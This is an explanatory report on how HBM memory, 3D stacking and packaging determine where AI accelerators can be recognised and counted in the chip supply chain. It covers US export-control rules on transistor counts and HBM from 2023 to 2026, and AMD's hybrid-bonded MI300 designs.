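# How HBM4 base dies, 3D stacking and co-packaged optics change where AI accelerators can be recognised in the supply chain

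## How AI accelerators were built until 2023, and what marks them out

An AI accelerator is a processor built mainly for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) and custom chips such as Google's TPU are both AI accelerators. A finished accelerator looks much like any other large chip, but it is easier to recognise during manufacture because few other products join a very large logic die (a die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer) to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). How firms divide the work determines which of them can see this combination, and that division has been changing since 2023.

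Two kinds of policy depend on recognising accelerators before they leave the factory. US export controls on advanced AI chips need a way to tell which chips they cover. The second kind, so far only proposed, is an international agreement to count AI chips and perhaps cap them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty under which inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the wafer to the data centre, and a council led by the US and China could limit yearly output. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight such proposals; six would track chip production and two would cap it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a central register of the main production facilities. Counting chips at the factory is attractive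 because counting them later is hard. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the world holds 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them.

The supply chain is narrow enough to make factory counting plausible. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic, and three firms produce HBM. But Scher and colleagues concede that there is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other chips. Inspectors under the 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty could weigh the trucks that left a factory, but inspectors can tell little about what a chip does from its outside. For current designs, Scher and colleagues would identify AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits.

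### The compute die

Nvidia designs its chips, such as the H100 it announced in 2022, but does not manufacture them. It sends the designs to TSMC, a foundry (a firm that makes logic wafers to other firms' designs). According to NVIDIA (2022), TSMC makes the H100's compute die on its 4N process. The die holds 80 billion transistors and measures 814 square millimetres.

The H100's die is close to the largest anyone can make. A lithography machine prints a wafer one field at a time, and a die cannot be bigger than the field. A magazine article on Readly (2024) gives the maximum as around 858 square millimetres and the size of the H100's predecessor, the A100, as 826. By area alone, a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for 86 dies of the H100's size, but the wafer's round edge and defects bring the number of good ones well below that.

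Most of the die does arithmetic, but part of it serves the memory. The memory controller schedules reads and writes. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) describes how it turns the processor's requests into memory commands, holds each request until the right section of memory is ready, orders the commands to keep the data wires busy, and enforces the timing rules. The controller also triggers the periodic refresh that keeps the memory from losing its contents. Next to it is the PHY, the physical-layer circuit that sends and receives signals at the edge of the die. In conventional HBM systems, the whole controller is on the processor's die, and each end of the link has a PHY.

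The H100 follows this pattern. Nvidia lists ten 512-bit memory controllers for five HBM stacks, or two controllers and 1,024 data wires per stack. The HBM circuits therefore give a foundry a second clue besides die size. An engineer who studied the layout could in principle tell that the die was meant for HBM before any memory had arrived. The engineer could not tell from this alone which product the die would end up in, because Nvidia sells the same design in versions with HBM3 and the older HBM2e.

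### The memory stack

TSMC processed the logic wafers, and a South Korean memory maker produced the HBM. KED Global's *SK Hynix to supply industry's best-performing DRAM to Nvidia* (2022) reported in June that SK hynix's HBM3 would go into the H100, and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, reported that mass production had begun. TechPowerUp's *HBM Supply Leader SK Hynix's Market Share to Exceed 50% in 2023* cites estimates by the market researcher TrendForce that SK hynix held half of the HBM market in 2022, Samsung 40% and Micron 10%. SK hynix was then the only one of the three to mass-produce HBM3.

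HBM is a stack of eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base die that connects them to the processor. Each DRAM die is 30 to 50 micrometres thick, thinner than most human hairs (TrendForce, *Breaking the Memory Wall*, 2025). Metal-filled holes called through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and signals up and down the stack. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that HBM's speed comes from the width of its connection, since each wire carries data at a mediocre rate.

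To turn ordinary DRAM wafers into HBM wafers, a maker has to etch holes for the vias, fill them with metal, grind the wafer from the back until the metal shows, and put tiny solder bumps on both faces. Only the top die of each stack has no vias. The vias also take up room. On Patel and colleagues' figures, SK hynix fits 0.296 gigabits on a square millimetre of its DDR4, a standard kind of DRAM, and 0.16 on a square millimetre of HBM3. The industry now quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity, because the equipment for these steps is the main bottleneck. An inspector at a memory fab could therefore tell HBM wafers from the rest and estimate the output from the number of machines.

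The base die of this period was a simple chip that passed signals between the processor and the DRAM dies. The controller on the compute die handled scheduling. *DL-PIM* (2025), a paper on processing inside memory, lists the die's parts as a PHY facing the processor, a central area for the vias, and an area for test circuits and test access.

Up to HBM3E, the improved version of HBM3, memory makers designed the base die's logic in-house and made the die on their own DRAM lines, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025), which draws on the Korean newspaper Digital Daily. TrendForce also reports SK hynix's own account that it used proprietary technology for base dies up to HBM3E. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists the switch to a logic process as one of the major changes in the next generation,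 HBM4.

The memory maker also assembled the stack. SK hynix melts the bumps of the whole stack in one batch and then fills the gaps with a protective compound, while Samsung and Micron press the dies together one layer at a time, with heat and a film between them. If 99 of 100 bonds succeed, a stack with eight DRAM dies on a base die has no failed bonds about 92% of the time. A count of DRAM wafers therefore overstates the number of usable stacks, and an exact figure requires a count after assembly.

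Up to this point the logic wafer and the memory had never been in the same building. TSMC's wafer fab handled only the processor, and SK hynix handled only the memory, though it knew how many stacks it had sold and to whom.

### Packaging, test and module

The processor and HBM were joined at packaging, the step that puts dies into the enclosure the chip is sold in. HBM cannot plug into a socket on a circuit board, as ordinary server memory does. Patel and colleagues count more than 1,000 wires between a processor and one HBM3E stack, too many for a circuit board or for the substrate, the small board a packaged chip rests on. The dies therefore need an interposer, a layer of much finer wiring, beneath them. Engineers call this arrangement 2.5D packaging because the dies lie side by side on a shared layer. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

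The interposer is itself made by wafer fabrication. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion*, a 2023 supply-chain study, the manufacturer starts with a blank silicon wafer, makes vias through it and adds layers of metal wiring. The interposer contains no transistors. WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* describes the later steps. The packager bonds the individual dies to the interposer wafer through microbumps, thins the wafer until the vias show, adds larger solder bumps underneath and cuts the wafer into units. Each unit then goes onto a substrate.

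TSMC joined the H100's compute die and memory. TechInsights' *NVIDIA H100 Hopper TSMC CoWoS-S Flip Chip Ball Grid Array*, the listing for a teardown report, identifies the package as CoWoS-S, the main variant of CoWoS, which uses a silicon interposer. Accounts differ on who then mounted the joined dies on the package substrate. AnandTech's *TSMC* reports that customers such as Nvidia wanted a product ready to ship and left the packaging of chips like the H100 to TSMC, which could not keep up with demand in 2023. DIGITIMES's *Chinese manufacturers to benefit from CoWoS-like structures and TSMC order surplus* says that TSMC makes the GPU wafer and the interposer and joins the dies, and that a packaging house then mounts the result on its substrate. A packaging house (OSAT) is a contractor that assembles, packages and tests chips.

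Each package then has to be powered up and tested, so the test records list every package. Testing also affects which version of the H100 a chip can be sold as. The full die has 144 processor blocks, but Nvidia specifies 132 for the faster version and 114 for the slower one, which lets it use dies with a few faulty blocks. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 does not name the firm that tests the chip or the one that builds the module.

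The module is the last step before the server. According to that NVIDIA white paper, the faster version sits on a custom board called SXM5, and four or eight of these boards go onto a larger baseboard that server makers buy as a unit. From this step on, recognising an accelerator takes no special skill because it has a product name and a catalogue entry. But this step is close to the point of sale, and an inspector who first sees accelerators here cannot know how many left the supply chain earlier.

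### Four tests for a marker

A marker is a physical feature or production record that tells an AI accelerator from other chips during manufacture. How useful it is depends on four tests:

- Does it separate accelerators from other chips?
- Can someone count it?
- Who can see it in the normal course of work?
- How costly is it to design away, that is, how much performance or money would a designer give up to build an accelerator without it?

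The first three tests together determine visibility, meaning how well a firm or inspector at one point in the supply chain can recognise and count the accelerators there. The fourth is about how long the marker will last once designers have a reason to avoid it.

| Marker in 2023 | Separates accelerators? | Can it be counted? | Who sees it? | Cost of designing it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die near the size limit | Partly | Yes, per wafer, less defects | Foundry | Moderate: split the die |
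| HBM attached to a logic die | Well | Yes, if the number of stacks per chip is known | Packager; the memory maker sees only the stacks | High: loss of memory bandwidth |
| 2.5D packaging | Fairly well | Yes, per interposer | Packager and interposer maker | High for any chip with HBM |

Die size is the weakest of the three markers. Some server CPUs and network chips are also very large, and a designer can avoid the marker by dividing the circuit across smaller dies. In Blackwell, which Nvidia introduced in 2024 as the successor to the H100's generation, two dies work as one GPU. Nvidia did this to get past the size limit, but a firm could use the same technique to build an accelerator from several ordinary-sized dies, provided they were joined by a fast link.

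HBM does much better on the first test. Patel and colleagues state that all leading accelerators for generative AI use it. Most consumer graphics cards do not, because it costs too much compared with ordinary graphics memory, according to HotHardware's *SK Hynix Beats Samsung To Market With First HBM3 DRAM*. Some products other than accelerators do use HBM, including a few CPUs and the network devices mentioned in *SK hynix to supply world's best-performing microchip HBM3 to Nvidia* (Kim, 2022).

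Converting a count of HBM stacks into a count of accelerators requires knowing how many stacks each product carries, and even for the H100 the published figures do not quite match. Nvidia lists five stacks and 80 gigabytes, the full die has controllers for six stacks, and HotHardware describes 96 gigabytes on the package with 80 accessible. The packager's parts list would settle the number, unlike the memory maker's sales figures. Stacks can also be removed after packaging. Patel and colleagues report that buyers in China have obtained export-restricted HBM by desoldering it from finished packages.

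In 2023, HBM was very hard for an accelerator designer to give up. The H100's HBM delivers about 3 terabytes per second. LaPedus's *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies* describes a 2026 AMD product for industrial use that puts LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM, in the processor's package and reaches up to 288 gigabytes per second, roughly a tenth as much. The comparison is rough because AMD did not build the product to compete with accelerators, but it gives an idea of the gap between HBM and conventional DRAM placed close to the processor. The gap may narrow, as Qualcomm plans an AI chip beside a stack of low-power DRAM and claims six times HBM's bandwidth per watt. First samples are due in mid-2027, and no such product was available in 2023.

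The third marker largely follows from the second, because a chip with HBM needs the fine wiring of a 2.5D package. This marker remains even if the type of interposer changes. TSMC also offers CoWoS-L, which combines a different kind of wiring layer with small embedded pieces of silicon, but the dies still lie side by side on a shared layer, and someone still has to make that layer and mount the dies on it.

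Packaging was therefore the best place to recognise an accelerator in 2023. The packager had the large die, the HBM stacks and the interposer together, and could count complete sets. TSMC both made and packaged the H100's compute dies, so it could compare the number of dies it had made with the number of packages it had filled. Other companies, such as the packaging houses ASE and Amkor, had done similar work, but according to SemiAnalysis they had to get their interposers from a foundry such as UMC, and those orders would have left a separate record.

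## 2023 to 2026: US export rules tied to transistor counts and HBM

When the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, it defined them by how fast they could compute, which a factory cannot easily determine by inspecting the silicon. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the export rules, therefore began adding tests based on HBM and on the amount of logic in a chip, measured in transistors.

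The performance test still decides which chips need a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the inputs in bits. A chip that does 150 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. The test also covers slower chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have a TPP of at least 5.92 per square millimetre of advanced logic. All these chips are listed as 3A090.a in the US control list. The speed used in the formula is the highest the manufacturer claims in its brochure, so the test works only if that claim is true.

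### Red Flag 19

In October 2023 the bureau introduced Red Flag 19, a warning sign that foundries could check for themselves. It applied to any chip or computer with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A company that comes across a red flag has to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. If the answers do not resolve the concern, it should ask the bureau for advice or apply for a licence. The H100, with 80 billion transistors and five HBM stacks, easily met the definition.

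By January 2025 the bureau had decided that the flag was too weak. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the performance limits, and the flag gave foundries no guidance on those orders. A customer could also order dies just under the threshold and hire a packaging house to build them into a more powerful package. Two dies of 49 billion transistors make a package of 98 billion, more than the H100 has, and a foundry that ships bare wafers does not see the dies being paired or the HBM being added.

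Even a foundry that did its own packaging could be unaware of a chip's performance. Its contract might forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway. The bureau was concerned because it had seen persistent attempts by Chinese and other buyers to get around the rules through intermediaries and shell companies.

### A separate test for HBM

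Until December 2024, the 3A090 entry covered HBM only as part of a finished chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added paragraph 3A090.c to cover HBM shipped separately. The bureau reasoned that China's own accelerators depended on imported HBM.

The test is a simple division:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (gigabytes per second) ÷ area of the stack or package (square millimetres)

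The control covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. All HBM in production at the time exceeded that threshold, while ordinary consumer DRAM is far below it. The H100's five stacks deliver about 3 terabytes per second, or 600 gigabytes per second each. If a stack covers 110 square millimetres, a realistic assumption, its bandwidth density is about 5.5 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

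The bureau chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would be easy to evade. A memory maker could sell smaller, slower stacks, and the accelerator's designer could use more of them at little extra cost. Halving both a stack's area and its bandwidth leaves its density unchanged, so doing this does not avoid control under 3A090.c. The control also applies whether or not the memory follows the HBM standards published by JEDEC, the industry's standards body, so a maker cannot avoid it by changing the interface and renaming the product.

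The choice of area is less robust, because the exporter has to use the area of the whole package for a stack inside one. On a literal reading, a stack with a bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second in an otherwise empty package of 300 square millimetres has a density of exactly 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which does not exceed the limit. An inspector who opened the package would notice the empty space immediately, but might miss it by checking only the data sheet.

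The control excludes packages that combine HBM with logic if their dominant function is processing. Those packages are subject to the performance test instead, so 3A090.c applies to a stack only until a packager attaches it to a processor. A package under the performance limits can therefore be exported with its HBM, which allows the desoldering that Patel and colleagues reported.

The control includes HBM permanently fixed to a logic die that serves as a control interface and contains a PHY. That describes the base dies of 2024 well enough, but it is less clear how the control applies to a base die that also holds a memory controller or does computing.

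South Korean memory is subject to these rules because the United States also claims jurisdiction over certain foreign products made with US technology, software or tools. A seller needs a licence to ship HBM to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China.

One exception to the licence requirement includes a working method for counting HBM stacks. Companies based in the United States or certain allied countries may send slower HBM, with a density below 3.3, to packaging sites in the restricted countries. The chip's designer must have bought the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the site. If a US or allied company runs the site, that company confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the result to the designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the seller, who compares the number of stacks in them with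 the number shipped.

A gap of more than 1% is a red flag, and the seller must resolve it before sending that designer or site any more HBM. If the seller can't, it must report the gap to the bureau within 60 days. Out of 10,000 stacks, 100 can go missing without raising the flag, enough for 20 accelerators with five stacks each. The count is fairly tight, but it doesn't cover the memory that matters for tracking accelerators. The H100's HBM is too fast for the exception, and the finished chips must generally stay below the performance limits.

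A month later, in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a count of through-silicon vias to its definition of "advanced" DRAM. US rules restrict exports to factories that make such DRAM. DRAM now qualifies if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, if it stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or if a die has more than 3,000 vias. The via count is useful because SK hynix's HBM3, at 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, is below the density threshold. The definition is used to identify factories, not shipments, but it is the clearest case of a US rule based on a feature visible on the memory wafer.

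### The foundry rule

The January 2025 rule mainly covered logic chips. The bureau had concluded that export controls would work better if they relied on "verifiable technical metrics" rather than the performance a customer declares. A foundry knows the process node because it runs the process. Establishing the transistor count of a finished package requires information from both the foundry, which knows how many transistors are on each die, and the packaging house, which knows how many dies go into each package.

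Foundries and packaging houses must now presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. (Non-planar transistors rise from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it.) The presumption applies only to these firms. Under Red Flag 19, a foundry could ship a chip unless something looked suspicious, but now it must treat the chip as controlled unless it can show otherwise.

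As a marker for accelerators, the process node is very crude. A phone processor made at 5 nm meets the definition just as an H100 does. The rule therefore depends on its exits, and there are three ways to rebut the presumption:

- An "approved" or "authorised" designer supplies a data sheet or other statement that puts the chip below the performance limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the package has fewer transistors than a set limit.
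- An approved packaging house packages the chip and gives the same attestation.

The bureau published a list of 33 approved chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, but also Boeing and the payments company Block. It also published a list of 24 approved packaging firms, including Amkor and ASE, as well as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also run foundries.

Authorised designers are a looser category, meant for firms the government has not yet vetted. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that mostly belong to the international export control agreements, and they cannot be located in Macau or a D:5 country or have a parent company there. They must also give the foundry information about themselves. Every quarter the foundry reports to the bureau who the designer is, which products it bought and how many.

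That is a count of advanced chips at the foundry, close to what a treaty on AI chips would need. But it leaves out approved designers, including Nvidia, because the bureau wanted to know about unfamiliar customers. A government that wanted to know how many accelerators exist would have to start with those designers.

### The transistor limits

The basic limit for an attestation is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. HBM comes in through a second, higher limit that is open only to packages without it:

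| Export completed in | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Not stated |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

HBM therefore makes no difference to the limit until 1 January 2027. After that date, a package with 32 billion transistors passes only if it has no HBM. The higher limits allow for the growth in ordinary chips' transistor counts with every generation, while the limit for chips with HBM stays the same.

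The note is carelessly drafted in places. It gives limits for 2027 and 2029 but not 2028, so on a literal reading the transistor limit for packages without HBM drops back to 30 billion in 2028. The bureau probably meant the 35 billion limit to last until 2029. Under another paragraph, foundries must presume that packages *below* the limits are controlled, whereas the bureau's explanation of the rule uses the word "exceeding". Foundries are unlikely to follow that paragraph literally.

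To count transistors, the firm does not have to count anything:

approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit on a square millimetre × die area in square millimetres

The H100's compute die, for example, measures 814 square millimetres. The bureau gives no densities, but if the process can fit 140 million transistors on a square millimetre, the approximated count is 814 × 140 million, or about 114 billion. Nvidia's own figure is 80 billion, so the formula overestimates by about 42%. This is because it uses the highest density the process allows, which real designs do not reach over the whole die.

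The estimate is deliberately high, so that a result under the limit guarantees the true count is under it too. In this example both figures are far above 30 billion, so the foundry cannot rebut the presumption with an attestation. Nvidia's place on the approved list does not help either, because its data sheet would have to show that the chip is below the performance limits.

The method matters more for medium-sized dies. A die reaches 30 billion transistors at 214 square millimetres if it has 140 million per square millimetre, but at 305 if it has about 98 million, the H100's actual average. For a die between those sizes, the firm can use the second method in the rule and estimate the transistor count from the layout file with standard design software. However, a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse that file, which was one of the bureau's original concerns.

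At the other end of the range, the limit can hardly affect a single die. If a 16 nm process fits 30 million transistors on a square millimetre, the largest die a lithography machine can print, at around 858 square millimetres, holds about 26 billion. Two such dies in one package would exceed the limit.

The limits therefore apply to an aggregate. Section 772.1 of the export regulations defines the "aggregated approximated transistor count" as the sum of the approximated counts of each "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" die within the final package. A die is included only if it is logic and either comes from a process at 16/14 nm or below or has non-planar transistors. In the H100's package, only the compute die qualifies. The interposer has no transistors, and the HBM, including its base dies, is made on DRAM production lines. The definition is harder to apply when a logic foundry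 makes the base die, as with HBM4, or when a manufacturer bonds memory directly onto logic.

Adding up the transistors across all the dies in a package closes the gap in Red Flag 19. Suppose a customer orders dies of 20 billion transistors each, to be packaged in fours. Each die is under the 30 billion limit, but the package has 80 billion. An approved packaging house cannot honestly attest that the package has fewer than 30 billion. If another firm does the packaging, nobody can give a valid attestation and the presumption stands. The decisive check is therefore at packaging, which was also where accelerators were easiest to recognise in 2023.

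The transistor total applies to each package separately, so a designer could still get around the rule by spreading an accelerator over several small packages on one circuit board. Signals between packages are slower and use more power than signals inside one. This is a serious drawback, but a buyer who cannot get anything better might accept it.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of US chip revenue, sent the bureau its comments in March 2025. Its members bear the cost of the rule, and several of the comments are requests for relief. Others describe real problems with using a transistor count as a marker.

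The most serious problem is timing. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, a foundry needs an attestation from the packaging house before shipping it the wafers. The package does not exist yet, so the packaging house can only vouch for the design it plans to build, and the association said an accurate statement about the final package was impossible. This weakens the whole check, because a packaging house might honestly attest to a plan with one die and later receive a revised order for four. The HBM exception handles this problem better because the seller compares the numbers after assembly.

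The association also asked the bureau to exclude dummy transistors, which are non-functional transistors that designers add to a layout so that etching and polishing work evenly across the die. The rule does not specify whether to count them. This matters only when a firm counts from the layout file, where the rule requires it to include "both active and passive" transistors, because the area formula uses only the process and the die size. Excluding dummies would make the count a better guide to computing power, but someone would have to check that the transistors labelled as dummies are unconnected.

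The association also objected to how the rules treated test chips, which a foundry makes to check its own process and may send to a packaging house before getting them back. It wanted these chips exempted, which seems harmless as long as they return to the foundry.

The association made a similar request for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes, usually a few hundred dies per design. It argued that there is little risk of anyone packaging these dies into a more powerful chip, because the transistor count of each die is fixed before it leaves the foundry. Its reasoning is weaker here, because a packager could still join several dies, which is the case the bureau was worried about. The small volume is a better argument, and the association offered a ceiling of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer in each production run.

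Finally, the association asked for a general exemption below 10 billion transistors, because the presumption covers every advanced logic chip, however small. If the bureau was concerned about small chips packaged with HBM, it was willing to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent such as a die-to-die connection. Without that condition, a designer could build a large accelerator out of exempt dies.

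The association said that only the firm that packages a chip can verify its transistor count, a point the bureau's critics could accept. It asked the bureau to keep companies that only test chips off the approved list.

### Changes in 2026

The first change of 2026 concerned finished accelerators. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed that it would deny licences for advanced chips going to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, provides for case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The bandwidth limit is a little more than twice the H100's memory bandwidth.

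Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined bandwidth of all connections between a chip and its DRAM, including HBM in the same package and graphics memory elsewhere on the board. It excludes only remote memory whose bandwidth is already counted in the chip's interconnect bandwidth. Unlike 3A090.c, this measure does not depend on area or on where the memory sits. If an accelerator designer replaced HBM with another fast DRAM, or bonded the memory on top of the processor, its bandwidth would still count.

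The policy requires an independent US laboratory to test a sample of working chips from every shipment before it leaves the United States, confirming the TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and amount of memory in the package. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so a chip packaged in Taiwan must first be sent to the United States to qualify.

The policy also caps exports to China and Macau, measured in TPP, at half of what US customers have received. The exporter has to tell the government how many units of the product it has shipped to those customers. This limits accelerators by number as well as by type, but it relies on sales records rather than on anything a foundry or packaging house sees.

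Under the 2025 rule, authorised designers had to apply for a place on the approved list to keep their status after 13 April 2026. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. Authorised status lasts for 180 days after the application, so a firm that applies on the last day keeps it until the end of June 2027. The bureau expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

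A larger change followed in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan to require licences for advanced chips worldwide, which the government had never enforced. It added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It also reduced the number of ways to rebut the foundry presumption.

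The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's best-known part requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 per chip. This requirement does not cover HBM shipped on its own.

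Foundries and packaging houses now have to consider the designer's location before the transistor count. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean technology newspaper, neither a foundry nor an approved packaging house can rebut the presumption by attesting to a low count if the designer is located in one of the five countries or in a country the US already treats as a concern, such as China or Russia. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries of concern. Chips from these designers can only use the route for approved and authorised designers.

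이 describes the aim as stopping Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting a design into pieces below the transistor limit and having foundries in South Korea or Taiwan make them. If so, the bureau no longer thinks a transistor count at the packaging house is enough when the customer may be dishonest. A small chip from a start-up in Singapore now needs either a licence or a designer the US government has vetted, even if everyone who handles it can see that it is not an accelerator.

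## From 2023: chips stacked on chips by hybrid bonding

A firm can add up the transistors in a package only if it knows every die inside. This is simple for the H100, which has one logic die beside its memory. It is harder for the MI300, which AMD launched in December 2023, because its compute dies sit on top of other logic dies. Hybrid bonding, which joins dies copper to copper without solder, holds them together.

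Memory makers plan to use hybrid bonding between the layers of HBM stacks, and several companies want to bond DRAM directly onto a processor. Most of the 2023 markers still apply to chips with stacked logic and hybrid-bonded HBM. Bonding DRAM onto a processor threatens those markers more, because a chip built that way may need neither a separate HBM stack nor an interposer.

### How hybrid bonding works

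The surface of each die is a layer of insulator, usually silicon oxide, with copper pads set into it. According to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026), both surfaces have to be almost perfectly flat and clean. The bond forms in four steps:

1. A machine polishes both surfaces until their height varies by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. The copper pads end up a few nanometres lower than the oxide.
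2. The bonding machine turns the surfaces towards each other and lines up the pads.
3. The oxide surfaces touch and stick together through van der Waals forces, a weak attraction that works only at very short range.
4. Heating to between 200 and 300 °C makes the copper expand until the pads meet and fuse.

One particle less than a micrometre across can hold the surfaces apart and break many connections at once. Hybrid bonding therefore needs a cleanroom and polishing equipment like a foundry's.

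The pitch of connections is the distance between the centres of neighbouring pads. Solder microbumps have usually had a pitch of around 40 micrometres, falling towards 10 in the newest memory. TSMC offered its hybrid bonding, called SoIC, at a pitch of 9 micrometres in 2023 and 6 in 2025, and plans 4.5 by 2029.

Halving the pitch quadruples the number of connections that fit in a given area. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024) gives a pitch of 9 micrometres for the hybrid bonds in one version of the MI300 and 35 micrometres for the microbumps between its lower dies. At those pitches, a square millimetre fits about 12,300 hybrid bonds, 15 times as many as the 820 microbumps it could hold. With so many hybrid bonds, a designer can move the cache or the memory controllers to another die and lose little speed.

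In wafer-to-wafer bonding, a machine joins two whole wafers, which the manufacturer later cuts into dies. The machine aligns the wafers only once, so the method is fast and allows a very fine pitch. The research institute imec and the toolmaker EV Group have shown a pitch of 0.2 micrometres. But the dies on both wafers must be the same size, and a bad die ruins the good one it is bonded to. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 81% of the pairs do. *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (Dhavaleswarapu, 2024) lists image sensors from Sony and TSMC and flash memory from the Chinese maker YMTC as examples of products made this way.

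Die-to-wafer bonding is slower than wafer-to-wafer bonding because the machine places dies one at a time. The finest die-to-wafer pitch reported at a packaging conference in May 2026 was 1 micrometre. But the manufacturer can test the dies first, discard the bad ones and combine dies of different sizes made with different processes. AMD uses this method for its stacked processors.

### Compute dies on top of I/O dies

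The MI300X is the version of the MI300 that competes most directly with the H100. According to AMD's white paper on the architecture, it has eight compute dies made on TSMC's 5 nm process and four I/O dies made on the 6 nm process. Each I/O die has two compute dies stacked on top and connects to two of the package's eight HBM stacks. Wccftech puts the transistor count at 153 billion, nearly twice the H100's 80 billion.

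SemiAnalysis estimates that an I/O die measures about 370 square millimetres, less than half the largest size a lithography machine can print. Smith and colleagues explain that AMD needed four because connecting eight HBM stacks and all the external links requires a long die edge. A single die with enough edge would have been far too large to print.

The near-limit die, already the weakest marker of 2023, is therefore gone. The HBM circuits are also no longer on the same die as the matrix arithmetic, where a foundry engineer could find both in the H100. In the MI300X, the arithmetic is on a 5 nm wafer and the HBM controllers and PHYs are on a 6 nm wafer. TSMC makes both, so it can connect the arithmetic with the HBM interface, but a foundry that made only the I/O die would see a medium-sized chip with an HBM interface and no sign of what it served.

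The MI300A, built for supercomputers, has six GPU compute dies and three CPU dies. AMD designed the GPU die specifically for this family, but the CPU die is the one in its ordinary server processors, with added pads for bonding. A foundry therefore can't use its count of those CPU dies to estimate how many accelerators AMD will build.

TSMC first bonds the logic dies into a block, but it still places that block on a CoWoS interposer beside the HBM, an arrangement the industry calls 3.5D. Whoever does this last step can recognise and count the accelerators as easily as in 2023. But if TSMC shipped the bonded blocks to an outside packaging house, that firm would receive each block as a single part and would need TSMC's records to know how many dies and transistors were inside. This matters because the US rules of January 2025 let approved packaging houses vouch for the total transistor count.

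TSMC's own count of bonded wafers is a new record an inspector could use. By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 190 I/O dies, enough for 47 MI300Xs. Tom's Hardware cites TrendForce's estimate that SoIC capacity was a few thousand wafers a month in 2024 and has roughly doubled each year. AMD's desktop and server CPUs use some of that capacity, so the inspector would also have to know which product was on each wafer.

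Later designs keep the same structure with larger numbers:

| Chip | Logic dies | Process of top and bottom dies | HBM stacks | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 8 compute on 4 I/O | 5 nm on 6 nm | 8 | 153 billion |
| AMD MI355X | 8 compute on 2 I/O | 3 nm on 6 nm | 8 | 185 billion |
| AMD MI455X | 8 compute on 2 cache, with 2 I/O alongside | 2 nm on 3 nm | 12 | 320 billion |
| Broadcom's lead AI design | 4 compute, 1 I/O | Not disclosed | 6 | Not disclosed |
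| Fujitsu Monaka (a CPU) | Cores on cache, with separate I/O | 2 nm on 5 nm | None | Not disclosed |

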